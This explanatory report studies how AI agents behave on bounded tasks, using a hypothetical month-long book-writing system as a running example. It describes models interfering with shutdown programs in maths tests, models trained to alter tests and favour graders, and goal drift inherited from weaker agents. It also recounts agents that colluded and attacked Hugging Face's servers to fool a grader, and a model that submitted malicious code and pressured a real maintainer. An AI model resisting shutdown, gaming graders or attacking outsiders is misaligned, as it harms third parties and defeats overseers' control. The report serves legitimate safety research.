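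The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they could pass by altering the tests. Both had learned to do so. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points on one coding style, up from 33 in the original model. In the Kimi K2.5 version, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that they had learned something broader about graders from the training.

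This is strong evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of one model on mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) later applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't teach it to favour the grader. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the method needs more adjustment.

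In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such habits extend by training a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model when no hacking or grading was involved. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. The sleep-book system's loop contains a visible grader for the whole month, so such a model might do in every chapter whatever it has learned to do under grading.

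Rewards can also spread good habits. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness about its reasoning, and the improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports gains on 44 of 53 benchmarks, though these conversations made up only a small share of the training. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating elsewhere. For a book-writing model, this suggests rewarding both chapters that pass and honest reports that chapter five can't pass. A model that pursues a high score would then have a reason to report the problem, though it might do so only when it predicted that someone would grade the report.

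### Goals that change during the work

So far we have assumed that a system keeps the aims it had when training ended. Alex Mallen questions this in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Mallen uses "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that want to do well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high reward for the current task. Because such aims are short-term and often take few resources to satisfy, these systems are safer in some ways than ones with long-term plans. But Mallen argues that their aims may change after training, once they are deployed.

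An assignment might start the change. A system told to "write this chapter" has little reason to influence anything outside the chapter, but one told to "make the public understand sleep" might pursue large effects for years. A cover-up could have a similar result. If the sleep-book system hides a failed check on day 8, it has a reason to hide the evidence on day 9, and by day 20 it may have a lot to lose if the operator looks through its files. Each step serves a short-term aim, but together they give the system a lasting interest in avoiding inspection.

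Another possible cause is the lack of any reward. A system that learned to seek high scores might notice during the run that nobody is scoring its work or going to train it again. It could then behave as if it were still in training, or fall back on other motives. It might also start to reflect on what it wants, and Mallen thinks the outcome would be very hard to predict.

One unusual call to the model could affect many others through shared memory. Suppose the sleep-book loop makes 5,000 calls, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of adding a note that the project must continue after day 30. The chance of at least one such note is about 39%, and every later call might read it. Mallen expects long-term aims to spread more easily than short-term ones through memory files, messages between systems or shared code, because a long-term aim gives a system a reason to recruit help.

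The calculation shows how a rare aim could get into the files, but not that the model would adopt it. On a later call, the model might ignore the note as irrelevant or delete it as a mistake. Whether it adopts the aim depends largely on its character and on whether it treats text in its own memory as an instruction. If it does, storing a system's goals in readable files, which makes them easier to inspect, also makes them easier to change by accident.

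Mallen calls the analysis speculative, and the existing evidence covers only parts of it. In one episode, the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, which Mallen treats as an example of an accidental character trait spreading through the system's public writing. The trait wasn't a long-term plan, however. As evidence about ambitious assignments, Mallen cites Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt found much of their misbehaviour while giving them very difficult, large-scope tasks, and Mallen thinks the difficulty probably caused a lot of it. Models may cheat more on such tasks because they can't succeed honestly. Neither case shows a wish for a good score turning into a lasting aim.

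Mallen suggests limiting the channels through which AI systems can pass hidden messages to one another, and auditing their aims throughout deployment, not only at the start. Mallen also proposes a new kind of safety test. In the usual test, a team of people plays a hostile AI and controls everything it does. In the new one, the team would control only a small fraction of the actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere. In the sleep-book run, the team could write one note in a hundred and see whether later calls delete those notes, ignore them or start to follow them.

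## What agents given bounded tasks have done

Since 2025, researchers have observed how real AI agents respond when something stops them from finishing a bounded task. In the best-known experiment, an agent working through a few easy maths problems is told that its computer is about to shut down.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of this kind with thirteen models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran the experiment. The agent requests one problem at a time and submits all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut down the machine. The agent can make the request anyway, which leaves the task unfinished, or interfere with the program that carries out the shutdown.

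Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered. The table lists some of the rates Palisade measured, starting with two from its first tests in 2025.

| Model | Instruction about shutdown | How often it interfered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | None | 79% |
| OpenAI's codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | The same, as a standing instruction from the developer | 23% |
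| The most resistant model in the full study | Do not interfere with it | 97% |

Models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown. In the first tests, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, whether or not the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions reduced resistance. Developers put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which OpenAI trains its models to follow over the user's messages. Unexpectedly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, and Palisade couldn't explain why.

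### Which instruction comes first?

In one experiment, the prompt told agents to solve problems and also to let the machine shut down, and they couldn't do both. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the prompt didn't make clear which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the experiment, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, and then changed the instructions, with 1,000 runs for each version.

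| What the experimenters told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because the researchers counted any action except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only submitted its answers early or saved its work. With the second wording, the model still sometimes tried to rename or disable the shutdown program. Whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress.

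The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs. In a one-week replication by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's. These samples are small for ruling out rare failures. A model's true rate of resistance could still be about 3% if it never resists in 100 runs, or about 0.3% if it never resists in 1,000.

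Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message might be a trick that was part of the real challenge. It did this in a third of the runs where it didn't comply and had no advance warning. With the warning, it complied more often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of the runs where it didn't comply. One of the researchers compared its situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the puzzle was to get round the voice.

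A commenter thought the original instructions were clear enough, since a student told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who comes for their pen have it wouldn't hide the pen. This is a fair objection to calling the instructions ambiguous, but it doesn't affect the main result, which is that correcting the wording removed the resistance.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But some models still resisted when Palisade told them that shutdown took priority over everything else. Google DeepMind's team tested Palisade's clarified prompts and also found them less effective than its own. One of Palisade's researchers added that, with enough searching, someone can find a prompt that removes almost any single behaviour. Palisade had found the resistance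 on about its second attempt, which suggests it didn't depend on unusual wording.

### Finishing or surviving

Both groups therefore favour an explanation based on the task. The last row of the table is the best evidence for it. All three models complied every time after submitting their answers, whereas a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before. Telling them that a newer model would replace them made no difference.

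Palisade found more resistance to shutdown when it warned models that they would never run again, but its instructions lacked the clear order of priority in Google DeepMind's. These models may have a mild preference for survival that a clear instruction outweighs. They may also have taken such a dramatic warning as a sign that they were in a story.

Another possibility is that the models were trying to get a good score. A reader of Palisade's first results rewrote the prompt to say that the model would get points for allowing the shutdown if a warning came, and otherwise for doing the maths. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and codex-mini resisted once. With an added warning that the model would never run again, no model resisted more than twice. The reader had adjusted the prompt using two of these models, so the results for those two overstate its effect. Still, the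 results fit a later finding by Højmark and colleagues that training can make a model's choices depend more on what it thinks its grader rewards.

The maths experiment can't separate these aims, because a model that wants correct answers, a finished task or a high score needs its machine to submit the answers in every case. An experimenter could learn more by promising the model that another copy would finish the problems after the shutdown. A model that wanted only the task finished would then have no reason to resist, while one that wanted to survive would still have one. It could also help to swap the roles in decisions about replacing software, which Migliarini and colleagues do to look for self-preservation bias, according to Davaripour's *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Davaripour asks a very small model to choose between keeping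 a process running and stopping it. The paper acknowledges that choosing to keep it running doesn't show that the model wants to survive.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's study, people disagreed about whether a model's motive matters. One commenter argued that a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because if almost every task goes better when the model stays on, it can rediscover this reason with each new task. The commenter expected longer training to strengthen this reasoning, and doubted that developers could add an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task. A co-author replied that it matters a great deal whether a model takes its goal from the prompt or brings the same goal to every conversation, because in the first case people can add a limit to the prompt and say that it takes priority.

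The author's distinction is useful to the operator of the sleep-book system, who can specify that a cancellation takes priority over finishing the book. It is less useful for problems the operator hasn't foreseen. Its usefulness also depends on the system treating a clear limit as a reason to stop, which hundreds of agents failed to do in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

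*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why the agents did this. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

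Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody can break into 30% to 40% of the practice programs through the specified weakness. The agents soon deduced their flags without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flags the wrong way. They started large joint projects to learn how the grader worked and how to deceive it, hoping to find clues on Hugging Face's servers.

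As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they attacked a real company to fool a grader they had only read about.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
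|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scoring program for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the analysis, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

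A score is part of the world state, so an agent that acts to get one has a world-directed goal, even if it has no goals about anything else in the world. An output-directed agent would have aimed for a break-in that used the specified weakness. Once it had learned that this was impossible, fooling the grader would not have served its goal. The agents that looked for solutions are harder to classify, because a real solution would serve either goal.

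The agents' interest in other people's computers seems to have been mostly instrumental. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have finished its run. Activity also fell when the attack turned up little about the scoring program, but by then many of the leading agents had stopped running, probably because something outside the test had stopped them.

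Confining the work to a single task didn't limit the damage, because the task could not be completed honestly. Blocking the permitted route had a similar but much milder effect in the *Instrumental Choices* experiments.

Ambiguity cannot explain this case either, because the instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible, the others were doing it, and it should continue. The wording may still have contributed, since the prompt presented the restriction as a condition for passing, and an agent focused on its score could treat that as something to get around. The operator of the sleep-book system could make a similar mistake by writing "chapters with invented sources will fail" when they mean "do not invent sources".

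Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Among the few that held back, one decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another asked the group whether it could use a hacked account to email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

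### Agents that gave up their own scores

Many agents worked for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs. METR reports that one agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment. The others urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

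That reasoning was common among the volunteers. An agent that had seen its flag too early believed the imagined grader would fail it whatever it did. An agent that cares only about its score gives up nothing by sacrificing a run that is already lost, though this doesn't explain why it would help. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate. They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

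At least one agent put its own task first. It had proposed a way to send the group information about the scoring program after submitting its answer, and it planned to try a more ambitious version itself. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the addition would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of spoiling its result might be more than 20%, so it deleted the addition.

The records therefore don't point to a single motive, but they make some long-term plans look unlikely. METR found in its scans that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, and the evasion it saw mostly concerned the agent's next step. METR can't rule out better-hidden plans, and it didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

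### The test at the AI Security Institute

A smaller incident later in July began in a similar way. On July 28, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

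Here too, the tasks had no apparent solution. AISI had set them up incorrectly, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI believes this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers also hadn't told the model not to trick people, because they hadn't realised that a model with safety training would need to be told.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario to test one charitable explanation, that the model thought everyone involved was part of the test. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. When the researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

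The replay is evidence that Mythos 5 gave more weight to completing the task than to avoiding harm it could recognise. It doesn't show whether the model wanted to solve the task or to get credit for solving it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better conduct might not carry over to ordinary use.

An agent's beliefs about its surroundings matter in other cases too. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which a testing partner told Claude in prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a mistake had given it access to the real internet. An agent that believes this may not expect to harm anyone. Because a concerning action can result from confusion as well as from bad intent, *Model Incrimination* develops methods for investigating such cases. It provides six environments in which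 models behave badly, so that investigators can practise finding out why.

Critics of staged experiments also object that researchers find alarming behaviour by searching for it. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out that this leaves it unclear how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The criticism is reasonable for the maths experiment. It applies less to the two incidents of July 2026, because the testers wanted to measure hacking ability and didn't expect attacks on outsiders. But those agents were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards off, and a model that writes about sleep would have fewer occasions to do anything similar.

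### Losing the goal

Agents can also fail through *goal drift*, which Arike and colleagues (2025) define in a technical report as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. The researchers compared agents' behaviour with a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. In some tests the environment offered competing goals. In others the agent first pursued a different goal as a means to its main one, and the researchers checked whether it returned to the main goal.

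All the agents drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and when their environment put pressure on them to change course. This seems to be partly because agents become more inclined to continue existing patterns as the text in front of them gets longer. Suppose the sleep-book system spends ten days summarising papers. By day 11 its working record contains hundreds of summaries, and it may write another when it should start chapter one. If it starts drafting as soon as someone clears the record, it was probably continuing a pattern rather than pursuing a new goal of collecting summaries. Measures of drift can show that an agent has stopped pursuing its assigned goal, but they don't establish that it has acquired another one.

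More recent models are better at this, but they can still pick up drift from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market and told them to maximise profits. Recent agents kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the records of weaker agents that had already drifted, the stronger agents often continued in the same wrong direction.

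An operator trying to save money could cause this by accident, by using a cheap model for the first two weeks of the sleep book and a better one for the rest. If the cheap model has started praising one sleeping pill instead of explaining the research, the better model may read those drafts and do the same. Giving the better model only the original instructions and the papers would remove the bad example but also discard useful work.

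The Hugging Face incident combined drift with excessive persistence. Agents that started with separate tasks found a message board full of other agents' plans, and many quickly adopted those plans, some at the expense of their own tasks. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, and the successor expanded the cheating research. METR didn't measure goal drift, so calling this goal drift is a guess. But an agent that held firmly to its own task would have been less likely to volunteer for an experiment that ruined that task.

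Reducing drift also has a drawback. Arike and colleagues point out that scheming becomes much more dangerous if a model can follow a deceptive goal coherently for a long time. *Inherited Goal Drift* adds that agents' difficulty in keeping a goal currently limits such risks. A sleep-book system that never loses track of chapter eight would also be better at hiding a deceptive goal for a month.

### Rules for staying within the task

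Developers have written rules about how far their models may go to finish a task. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows a model to pursue goals in the real world only within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and what resources it may use or acquire. It must include a timer, after which the model stops or asks for renewed approval. For the sleep-book system, the scope might allow it to spend up to $500 on papers and to email researchers, and require new approval every five days.

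Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It warns that a model on a long task will meet obstacles such as failed tests and refused permissions, and may use motivated reasoning to reach conclusions that let it finish some version of the task. It says it is much better for the model to report that it can't do the task as specified than to bypass a safeguard. It also asks the model not to undermine legitimate human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

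Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it appeared in September 2026, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

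The three documents would mostly lead to the same behaviour in this section's cases. A model that followed any of them would have let the maths test end early and reported its ExploitGym task as impossible. They differ more when nobody has thought of the relevant rule, as when AISI didn't tell Mythos 5 to avoid tricking people. An agreed scope helps if the model treats anything outside it as forbidden, but the model must then often stop and ask, which is awkward in a run meant to last a month without supervision. Judgement can cover cases that nobody listed, but Mythos 5 had the judgement to call the attack harmful when asked and carried it out anyway. A duty to fail rather than break the rules is easy to understand and check, but it does little where no rule applies.

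None of these documents is evidence of what a model wants. OpenAI trained its models to put developers' instructions above users', yet in Palisade's tests they obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it came from the developer than when it came from the user. The rewards used in training can also work against a rule about failing honestly. If developers give every unfinished task a score of 0, an agent that stops at an obstacle scores lower than one that gets past it by breaking the rule without being caught.
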